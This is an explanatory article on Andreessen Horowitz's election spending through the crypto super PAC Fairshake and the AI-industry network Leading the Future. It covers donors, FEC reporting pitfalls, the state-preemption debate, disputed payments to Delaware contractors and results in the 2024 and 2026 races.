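# Andreessen Horowitz's political spending on AI: Fairshake and Leading the Future

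## From podcast to political money: a16z and Fairshake, 2023 to 2024

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Californian venture capital firm that raises money from investors to buy stakes in young technology companies. Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded the browser company Netscape, started it with Ben Horowitz in 2009. The firm has backed Meta, Airbnb and Lyft and now manages more than $100 billion, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. It also holds large stakes in cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence companies, whose value depends a good deal on what the federal government allows.

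For years Andreessen Horowitz's founders argued about technology policy mainly in essays and on their podcast. In late 2023 they also began spending money on elections. The firm became one of three main donors to Fairshake, a political group the crypto industry set up to influence races for Congress. In 2025 the founders helped launch Leading the Future, a group modeled on Fairshake that opposes restrictive AI regulation.

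### How a super PAC works

Fairshake is a super PAC, a type of political committee that may spend without limit. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects reports of federal campaign money, explains in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* that these committees may take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees. Federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate's campaign and bars corporations from giving to it at all. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties, or coordinate its spending with them. It buys its own advertisements for or against candidates, which the law calls independent expenditures.

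Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that this does not always reveal the original source of the money, because a donor can be an organization with donors of its own. Committees also report independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours but receipts only monthly or quarterly, so a committee can seem to have spent more than it raised. Tech Influence Watch's *About* page gives this as one reason campaign totals often don't add up. Molly White, a technology researcher and persistent critic of the crypto industry, runs the site, which she called Follow the Crypto until that name became too narrow to cover AI money.

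Most members of Congress have to win two elections. Voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, usually held in spring or summer, and the nominees face each other in the general election in November. Where one party nearly always wins the seat, its primary in effect decides who wins. Far fewer people vote in primaries, so the same advertising budget has more effect. In California, however, all candidates for a Senate seat run on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the general election regardless of party.

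### The firm's case for entering politics

Horowitz announced the change on December 14, 2023, in *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023). He argued that governments were taking more interest in technology and could help or do great damage. He credited good rules with letting the internet thrive in the 1990s and blamed politicized ones for killing nuclear power. Large technology companies already had a voice in Washington, he argued, but they used it to protect their monopolies, which left start-ups without one. The firm would therefore get involved in politics "for the first time" as "non-partisan, one issue voters", supporting candidates who favored "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and opposing those who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

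Horowitz thought AI should have to obey existing law, but that government should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs measure the computation used to train a model, and regulators had begun to use them to decide which models to cover. He wanted clear rules for crypto that would remove bad actors. In biotechnology, he thought safety procedures from an earlier industrial age risked harming more people than they saved.

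The firm began giving money before Horowitz announced it. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake* page, which draws on FEC filings, dates the firm's first $5 million to October 23, 2023, and another $14 million to December 13, the day before Horowitz's post.

The founders discussed the subject on their podcast, the Ben and Marc Show, in April 2024. In the episode, *Politics & the Future of Tech* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), they again argued that the interests of "Big Tech" conflict with a good technological future. They also argued for decentralized AI, meaning AI that a few large companies do not control. Horowitz said that America's character over the next hundred years was at stake.

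Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, 2024. They called start-ups "Little Tech" and described bad government policy as the greatest threat to them. They argued that American economic and military power rests on technology, and that new technology comes mostly from start-ups. In their account, established companies that grow large enough win laws that new rivals cannot afford to comply with, which is known as regulatory capture. Productivity growth then slows, living standards stall, and politics becomes a fight over how to divide existing wealth. Start-ups lose to larger companies partly because they are absent from Washington. Andreessen and Horowitz therefore said they would support politicians who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it, and work in good faith with those in between, "regardless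 of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

That last phrase is where a one-issue donor is most open to objection, because whoever wins a seat with the help of technology money also votes on abortion, taxes, judges and war. A donor who ignores those subjects still helps to decide them. As far as the founders answered this objection, they said that technology underlies prosperity and security and so deserves to rank with any other political issue. Plenty of groups on the left and right also judge candidates by a single test, and few people think this alone makes those groups illegitimate.

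But a16z may have more than one issue. *The Little Tech Agenda* also covers military purchasing, skilled immigration, nuclear power and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which the founders said would kill venture capital. They also complained that regulators were stopping large companies from buying start-ups. That complaint is awkward for a campaign against Big Tech, but less so for an investor that wants to sell its stakes in start-ups.

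Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, had made a related but blunter objection within days of Horowitz's first post. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, Karpf (2023) wrote that the firm would do what companies normally do and fund candidates who helped its investments while opposing those who threatened them. He challenged readers to show him a corporate political committee that behaved otherwise. He also thought legislators were looking harder at a16z's companies because they had been paying attention, not because they had turned pessimistic. His examples were Axie Infinity, a crypto game whose collapse hurt thousands of players in the Philippines, and Civitai, a marketplace for AI models where users could offer payment for fake pornography of real people.

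The founders may sincerely believe that what is good for their portfolio is good for the country, and Karpf's point does not refute that. But it does mean that an outsider can't easily tell whether they are acting on principle or out of self-interest, since on crypto and AI either motive would lead them to support the same candidates. The presidential race does little to show which motive is at work, though Fortune (2024) reported that both founders were backing Donald Trump by mid-July 2024.

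### Fairshake's design

Most of the firm's money went to Fairshake, a committee that other donors also funded and professional operatives ran. *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, a statement from the firm's digital assets arm, a16z crypto, said the firm would not control how Fairshake used its donation. It said the firm was donating because the only way to counter the lobbies of big banks and big technology companies was to show that crypto "can be a force, too".

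Fairshake registered with the FEC in March 2023. It leads a network of committees and funds two affiliates, Protect Progress, which supports Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans. The split presumably makes the money easier to accept, since a candidate in a party primary gets help from a committee that backs only that party. Fairshake also buys advertisements under its own name to support members of both parties and oppose other candidates.

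*Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (Duong, 2026), a study for the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, describes how the network chose its races. The network spent heavily in primaries, usually those of the party likely to hold the seat, and often on candidates who already had a good chance of winning. This makes sense for a lobby even if its money doesn't change the result, because a grateful winner can be useful to it. The network also spent in some close general elections, where it supported Republicans as well as the Democrats Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

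Fairshake opposed candidates less often than it supported them, but its opposition got far more attention. Besides opposing Katie Porter in California, it spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.5 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri, according to The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics*. Bowman and Bush both lost their Democratic primaries, but they had also fallen out with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, so crypto money was at most one factor in their defeats.

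A large reserve made the threat credible. On May 31, 2024, five months before the election, the lead committee alone held $107.0 million in cash, according to Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024). A legislator deciding how to vote on a crypto bill could not know which races that money would go to. The network put little effort into persuading anyone about the technology. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), summarizing Charles Duhigg's investigation for The New Yorker, quotes a former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase who said that Fairshake was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

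The network's advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, so a voter could see one many times without learning who wanted what from Congress. The ads against Porter, Bowman and Bush did not mention blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, and Duong found that most of the network's messages had nothing to do with the crypto industry.

### Who paid, and how some reports counted the money twice

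Very few people and companies financed all this. Follow the Crypto's page for Fairshake, which runs to late October 2024, lists $46.5 million from Coinbase and people connected with it, $45 million from the payments company Ripple and $44 million from a16z. Together these make up more than four-fifths of the $162.5 million that the lead committee had raised. The trading firm Jump Crypto gave $15 million, and Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the exchange Gemini, gave $5 million between them. The concentration was most extreme in May 2024, when Coinbase, Ripple, a16z and Jump gave all but about $9,000 of the $85.0 million that Fairshake took in.

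By then, the firm put its own giving at $47 million. The $44 million figure covers only the lead committee and leaves out the $1.5 million given to each of the two affiliated party arms in 2023, which Blockworks' *A16z backs crypto super PACs with $25M donation* records. Schwartz (2024), in *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push*, also put the total at $47 million after the gift of May 30.

Just before the 2024 election, the firm also promised Fairshake over $23 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024). Chris Dixon, who leads the firm's crypto arm, wrote that the firm would support policymakers of either party who worked toward practical rules, whatever the election's outcome (CoinDesk, 2024). In January 2026, Fairshake disclosed another $24 million from the firm and $25 million from Ripple, and said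 its network held more than $193 million, a figure reported in Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026).

| Date | a16z's gift | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2023 | $5 million | Fairshake |
| December 13, 2023 | $14 million | Fairshake |
| 2023 | $3 million | Protect Progress and Defend American Jobs, $1.5 million each |
| May 30, 2024 | $25 million | Fairshake |
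| Announced November 2024 | more than $23 million | Fairshake and affiliates, for 2026 |
| Disclosed January 2026 | $24 million | Fairshake and affiliates, for 2026 |

The sum is a little over $94 million. The firm gave $47 million by May 2024. The New York Times, in an analysis that Engadget summarized, counted $47.5 million to Fairshake for the 2026 cycle, which is almost certainly the total of the last two rows of the table and separate from the earlier $47 million. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, credits the founders with $70 million to crypto super PACs "last cycle", which equals the earlier $47 million plus the $23 million in the table. Adding the Times figure to the Brennan Center's would count that $23 million twice.

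A more common error is to count the same gift twice because of how it appears on the FEC's forms. When a firm such as a16z gives money, the committee reports the gift and then names the owners to whom it is attributable. These extra lines, called "memo items", show whose money it was and add nothing to the total. Fairshake's report for May 2024 lists $25 million from AH Capital Management, the firm's legal name, followed by $12.5 million each for Andreessen and Horowitz. The committee counts $25 million in its total for the month, but adding up all three lines gives $50 million.

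Some databases overstated Fairshake's receipts. DL News' *Why crypto's Fairshake super PAC has raised 20% less money* compared the FEC's online figure of about $203 million in receipts through June 2024 with contributions of roughly $162 million. The gap included the a16z memo items, refunds from an advertising buyer, and cryptocurrency gifts, which the database counted once on arrival and again on conversion into dollars. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that many journalists rely on for campaign finance data, confirmed to DL News that its own figure was inflated because it pulled data directly from the FEC database.

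In August 2024, a16z added a note to its statement saying that the firm, not its founders personally, had given to Fairshake. The firm is right about the source of the money, but the distinction matters less for judging influence because the FEC filing attributes half of the money to each founder.

Money raised, transferred and spent must also be counted separately. By late October 2024, Fairshake, the lead committee, had raised $162.5 million, transferred $64.25 million to other crypto committees and spent $40.7 million itself. Transferred money becomes spending when an affiliate buys an advertisement. Adding the affiliates' receipts to Fairshake's would therefore count the transfers twice, while counting only Fairshake's own spending would miss the network's largest campaign, which ran entirely through Defend American Jobs. Duong puts the whole network's spending at $131 million across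 71 congressional races in the 2024 cycle. Nearly two-fifths of that went to two races.

### Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown

Porter, a Democratic member of the House from Orange County, ran in 2024 for the California Senate seat that Dianne Feinstein had held. Follow the Crypto puts Fairshake's spending against her at $10,044,813. This was virtually all of the lead committee's independent expenditures in the first five months of the year.

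Porter's record on crypto made her an odd target. An ally described it to the Los Angeles Times as "somewhat minor". Stand With Crypto, an industry-aligned nonprofit, gave her an F, but the Los Angeles Times' *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (2024) found little basis for the grade. One of the grounds was a vote against a crypto bill in a committee she did not sit on. Another was her complaint about "shadowy crypto billionaires", which she had posted in response to Fairshake's attack on her. Her closeness to Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the industry, probably mattered more.

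The advertisements called Porter a fake and a hypocrite. They mainly accused her of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). Her campaign called this misinformation, and Google took down one of the advertisements for breaking its advertising policies.

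Porter finished a distant third in March 2024, behind the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey, and missed the general election. Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress". But Schiff's campaign strategy could also explain her loss. He and his allies spent heavily on advertisements telling Republican voters how conservative Garvey was, because they hoped to face a Republican rather than another Democrat in a strongly Democratic state. California's top two primary finishers advance regardless of party, so Republican support for Garvey made it harder for Porter to reach second place. Schiff also had the support of senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. Dennis Kelleher, who heads the financial watchdog group Better Markets and often opposes the industry, told the Los Angeles Times he was "extremely skeptical" that the crypto advertisements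 had any impact.

Sawyer Hackett, a spokesman for a progressive committee that backed Porter, was less dismissive. He thought the $10 million had "probably contributed a significant amount" to her loss, and she did win a smaller share of the vote than polls had predicted. The advertisements may well have lost her votes, but it is much harder to believe that they kept her out of the top two, given how far behind she finished. Whether they did may not have mattered much to the industry, which was citing her defeat as a warning to other candidates within days of the primary, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024).

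Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a three-term Democrat, was a more natural opponent because he was a longtime skeptic of the crypto industry and chaired the Senate Banking Committee, through which crypto legislation had to pass. His Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, had founded a company that used blockchain for car titles. According to Follow the Crypto's *Ohio* page, Defend American Jobs spent $40,134,927 supporting Moreno, about four times what Fairshake had spent on Porter.

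Moreno won. Mascaro and Jalonick (2024) reported on election night, in *Democratic Sen. Sherrod Brown defeated in Ohio*, that Brown was the first incumbent senator to lose that year. Defend American Jobs immediately claimed credit, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (Fortune, 2024).

The claim is more plausible here than in California, because the race was close and the sum was enormous. But Ohio had moved a long way to the right. Trump carried it by about eleven points on the same ballot, while Brown lost by less than four, so he ran well ahead of his party and still fell short. Moreno also campaigned on other subjects, among them transgender athletes in women's sports. Forty million dollars could have supplied the last few points, or Brown could have lost without it; a single election does not allow anyone to separate the two. (He won a Senate seat back in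 2026, against even heavier industry spending.)

Fairshake reported that its candidates had won 91 percent of their races over the whole cycle, and offered this as proof that "the voters last year were clear". White (2026) disputes this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, arguing that most of those candidates were going to win anyway. The advertisements also undercut Fairshake's claim, because voters who had heard about Porter's donors and almost nothing about digital assets could not send a clear message about crypto.

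## The launch of Leading the Future, August 2025 to early 2026

By mid-2025 the AI industry's most pressing political problem was state legislation. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and states were writing their own. Two of their bills became law as New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax and spending measures. The Senate removed it after members of both parties objected, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A second push to limit state AI laws also failed that year, according to NOTUS,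 a Washington news outlet.

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The industry had sought it from a Republican Congress and lost, even with a sympathetic White House. The industry evidently needed more members of Congress who would vote its way, and Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, to elect them.

### Who started it

The Wall Street Journal reported that Collin McCune of a16z and Chris Lehane of OpenAI held talks before the launch. McCune oversees the firm's political strategy and previously worked for the House committee that handles financial legislation, according to a16z's *Collin McCune* page. Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI and helped start Fairshake.

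OpenAI has confirmed part of this. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a spokesperson who said Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but had no current involvement. Transformer, which covers the politics of AI, also found that people in AI policy circles thought Lehane had picked one of the group's two leaders, which neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied when asked. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, calls the group Lehane's "brainchild", which is more than the public evidence supports. The talks fit what OpenAI has admitted, but a16z declined to comment to Transformer, and what the two men agreed remains unknown.

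### What the group wanted

The launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described a bipartisan effort to elect "pro-innovation candidates at scale". The group would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the politicians who supported them. It would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and expand nationwide in 2026. Its nonprofits would score legislators on their votes and respond to what the group considered misinformation.

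The statement did not mention preemption. The group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, came closer to doing so in a joint comment to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, where they complained of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". McCune warned in his own post that without the right policies, "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it American economic strength and national security.

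Leading the Future soon made its demand for a single national law explicit. Later in 2025, the group and its nonprofit arm ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Transformer. By January 2026, the group was promising to back candidates of either party who would pass a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase NOTUS called an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

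### The argument over preemption

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could still favor a single national rulebook. Companies offer the same model in every state, so a strict law in California or New York can change the product for people who never had a vote on it. Complying with many different laws also costs money, and much of that cost is the same for a ten-person firm as for Google, so differing state laws favor the large companies that a16z says it wants to challenge. The federal government also has expertise and intelligence on catastrophic risks and Chinese military power that no state legislature can match. Separately, a16z's policy staff argue on the firm's podcast that rules should address harmful uses of AI rather than how developers build models. Under that approach, a government could still punish fraud committed with AI.

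Opponents reply that this is an argument for passing a good national law first. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, even if Congress never replaced their laws. It would also have removed much of the industry's reason to negotiate, since a company that already has relief from state rules gains little from a federal bill. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from Molly White's newsletter that tracks the network's money, lists state rules on consumer protection and liability among the protections at stake. In an April 2026 letter quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, advocacy groups urged Democrats to refuse the network's help, citing concerns including harms to children, lost jobs and deepfakes.

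The start-up argument is also weaker against the laws the industry fought hardest, the RAISE Act and SB 53, because they apply mainly to the largest developers and cost a ten-person firm little or nothing. The argument is stronger against state laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, which can apply to small companies. States can also reduce the patchwork of state laws by copying one another. Lehane has proposed something similar, which he calls "reverse federalism", in which strong state laws serve as the model for a federal one.

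So the two sides disagree less about whether national rules would be useful than about what those rules should contain and whether state laws should be blocked before national ones exist. The opponents have the stronger argument here. Uniformity is a real benefit, but a moratorium achieves it by leaving every state without rules.

Leading the Future has named few rules that it would accept. In April 2026, its leaders told Axios that they wanted a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities", which almost any bill could claim to do. Two later endorsements were more specific. By about June 2026, the group had endorsed the RAISE Act, and its nonprofit had endorsed SB 315, an AI safety bill in Illinois. Transformer noted that both moves followed OpenAI's own shift toward such laws, while another group that a16z backs, the American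 Innovators Network, had opposed both bills. The endorsements cost little. New York had already enacted the RAISE Act, whose sponsor the network had spent millions to defeat, and the Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315. (Congress still had not settled the question of preemption when the midterms arrived.)

### The parts of the network

The founders copied Fairshake's design, including an affiliate for each party, and hired Vlasto from Fairshake. He had been its spokesman since 2023 and had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). Moffatt, a Republican, ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republicans.

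Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, collects most of the money but had bought no election advertisements of its own by late April 2026. It passes money to two affiliates that buy them. Think Big, which registered with the FEC in October 2025 and names Vlasto as treasurer, supports Democrats. American Mission, which registered in August 2025, supports Republicans and shares its treasurer, Britney Gonzalez, with Leading the Future. Each affiliate received $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

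The network also works in state politics, where committees report to state authorities. Leading the Future gave $3 million in early 2026 to American Mission Florida, which supported Representative Byron Donalds for governor. In October 2026, the network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favor data centers. Citation Needed puts its spending at $2.5 million.

The remaining part, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4), a type of advocacy nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Nathan Leamer directs it. According to NOTUS, such a group can run ads that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI and usually report little more than its yearly income to the tax authorities, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Build American AI paid social media influencers to warn about Chinese AI. In June 2026, it admitted that an outside vendor had run anonymous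 fake accounts on X.

Accounts differ on who controls the network. Leamer told Transformer in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later said the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, the group that funds his. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. OpenAI said neither the company nor its president, Greg Brockman, had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, who gave heavily to the super PAC. If so, he misidentified the legal donor but may still be right that the funders have a say.

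### Who paid

Andreessen and Horowitz gave about two-thirds of the money that the network's super PACs disclosed, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave almost all the rest.

| Donor | Date | Total | Share of $75.85 million | Share of $80.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | August 22, 2025, and February 11, 2026 ($12.5 million each) | $25 million | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| Ben Horowitz | August 22, 2025, and February 11, 2026 ($12.5 million each) | $25 million | 33.0% | 30.9% |
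| Greg Brockman | September 12, 2025 | $12.5 million | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Anna Brockman | September 12, 2025 | $12.5 million | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Ron Conway | October 21, 2025 (to Think Big) | $500,000 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | Late 2025 (to American Mission) | $250,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | August 22, 2025 | $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The table has two sets of shares because the usual total seems to be $5 million too high. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million, made up of $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But $5 million of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future, so the total includes it twice. The total correctly excludes the $5 million that Leading the Future transferred to American Mission. Outside donors gave $75.85 million in all.

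The founders also gave through their firm. Leading the Future's FEC report for 2025 lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management and attributes half to each founder, as Fairshake's did. In a complaint to the FEC in May, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), an election-law watchdog, counted the firm's gifts twice by listing $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder. Its list therefore adds up to $125.1 million instead of $75.1 million.

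Conway is the most surprising of the small donors. A Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor, he had given $500,000 to Fairshake. As Moore describes, he broke with it angrily in 2024 over its advertisements against Sherrod Brown. A year later he was again giving alongside Andreessen and Horowitz, though his money went to the arm that supports Democrats. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave through his company to the Republican arm. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave less than either man.

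### $125 million, $140 million and what the filings show

Leading the Future has consistently announced more money than its super PACs reported. At launch it announced more than $100 million "already committed", which suggests the total included pledges as well as payments. In January 2026, it said the whole network, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and held $70 million in cash. The network's FEC filings showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April it had announced more than $140 million in total, compared with $75.85 million in disclosed gifts.

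That leaves about $74 million of the January figure to explain. Roughly $20 million of it was cash held outside the federal super PACs, presumably by Build American AI. The other $54 million must have been either money the nonprofit side had already spent or money donors had promised but not yet paid.

Some of the announced total was almost certainly money promised but not yet paid. The total rose by about $15 million between January and April, but Andreessen and Horowitz paid $25 million in February alone. Unless the group was rounding very loosely, it had already counted about $10 million of that gift in January.

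Nonprofit money explains another part of the gap. The super PACs reported far too little spending in 2025 to pay for the $10 million preemption campaign, so if the campaign cost that much, most of the money came from undisclosed donors. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the nonprofit Build American AI claimed to have $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers. If it held a similar sum in April, that would cover most of the remaining gap of about $64 million. Leading the Future is not the obvious source, since it reported giving the nonprofit only $500,000 in 2025.

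The $140 million therefore consists of about $76 million that named donors paid to super PACs and about $64 million of nonprofit money and pledges. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $64 million was only pledged. The split matters because a pledge can go unpaid, as a second gift from Brockman later did.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), published in September, puts the AI industry's giving to its super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms even higher, at more than $180 million. It presents this as a small group of companies and investors following the crypto industry's example to buy the policies they want. It proposes fuller disclosure, stricter rules against coordination with candidates, and ultimately an end to unlimited election spending. But its total includes money from the AI company Anthropic, which has funded Public First, a rival network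 that wants tighter regulation. The concern about a few rich donors crowding out everyone else still holds, but the industry does not share one set of demands.

### Payments through two Delaware companies

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint of May 5, 2026 concerns payments by two super PACs in the network, Think Big and American Mission. Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used mailbox services in Nevada as their addresses. The complainants found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, from polling and television advertisements to text messages and bank fees.

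The payments grew as the campaign went on. By late October, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. These payments total $38.7 million, well above the investigation's headline figure of "more than $30 million."

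Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. An exception, dating from the FEC's 1983 advice to Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, lets a committee that hires a genuine contractor leave out the contractor's own suppliers. The FEC reasoned that the contractor was separate from the campaign, bargained with it independently and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these criteria and exist only to hide the firms that did the work.

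There are plausible reasons to hide suppliers' names. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that political consultants usually work for one party and may not want to appear in the records of a group that helps both. Some may not want the public to connect them with the AI industry. Hiding the names also makes it harder for investigators to check whether a super PAC is illegally coordinating with a candidate who uses the same firm.

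The evidence that these are not ordinary contractors is strong but circumstantial, and the complaint acknowledges that public records do not show whether the companies have their own staff. The law is less clear. In an older case cited in the complaint, the Louisiana Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted paying a phone-bank firm through another contractor to hide its connection to the white supremacist David Duke. Investigators in that case could name the hidden firm, but the complaint against the AI super PACs names none. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought the duty applies only when the first company is a conduit for the intended recipient. The Campaign Legal Center disagrees and has challenged the dismissal in court.

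Leading the Future told Wired that its practices were legal, according to Bot Mutiny, but did not answer The Intercept's questions. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reported that by May 2026 it had had fewer than four for more than a year. It still had fewer than four in the last week of October, so voters went to the polls without learning which firms the two super PACs had actually paid.

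## The 2026 primaries and the campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future got its first results in early March 2026, when all three House candidates backed by its Republican arm, American Mission, won their primaries. In Texas, the group spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, formerly the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and $511,000 supporting Jessica Steinmann, a former Justice Department official, according to the Texas Tribune. It spent about $500,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

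Gober and Steinmann were running for safe Republican seats whose incumbents were retiring, so winning the primary nearly guaranteed a place in Congress. Buckhout was running for a less certain seat. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026) called it a swing district in February, while Axios counted it as Republican because new boundaries had made it more favorable to Trump.

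A super PAC probably gets the most for its money in an open primary for a safe seat. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober. But Steinmann also had Trump's endorsement, and the group sometimes waited for a front-runner to emerge. In a district around Lubbock, Texas, it stayed out of the first round, then spent $579,000 on the businessman Tom Sell after he had won 40 percent of the vote, more than double any opponent's share. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits", not to change the minds of politicians who disagreed.

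Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, faced a harder test in Illinois later that month. It supported two former members of Congress seeking to return, both in Chicago-area districts so Democratic that the primary would decide the seat. It spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, by Citation Needed's count. Jackson lost and Bean won. Common Dreams reported that crypto and pro-Israel groups had also helped Bean, so her win can't be attributed to AI money alone.

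By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jackson had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The record is less impressive than it looks. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that AI committees mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. Two of Think Big's larger beneficiaries, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, were sitting members of Congress from New York.

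### Advertisements that left out AI

Few voters could have guessed from the advertisements that AI was the reason for the spending. American Mission presented Gober to Texas Republicans as a "MAGA warrior", a reference to Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". Think Big, funded by the same donors, told Utah Democrats that they could trust Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Illinois, Think Big praised Jackson and Bean for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. American Mission came closest to mentioning AI in Texas, where it cited Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China" and promised that Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation".

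The pattern held well beyond these races. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates. She compared examples from Google's public archive of political advertising with FEC filings and found that the ads often did not mention AI, whether they came from Leading the Future or from Public First, the rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Both networks' ads also sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which party's voters each ad targeted.

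Koltai also traced the money behind the ads. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. A viewer who looked up an ad's sponsor would find an affiliate with a bland name, and would have to trace the payments back another step to find Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Tracing Public First's money may not reveal any donors, because the nonprofit that funds its super PACs doesn't have to name the people who fund it.

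Leading the Future has not fully explained why its ads leave out AI. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told NBC News that the group used a questionnaire and candidates' public records to find the most "pro-innovation" ones, and that the debate over AI was "still in its infancy". Brad Carson of Public First addressed the question more directly, saying "we know AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind".

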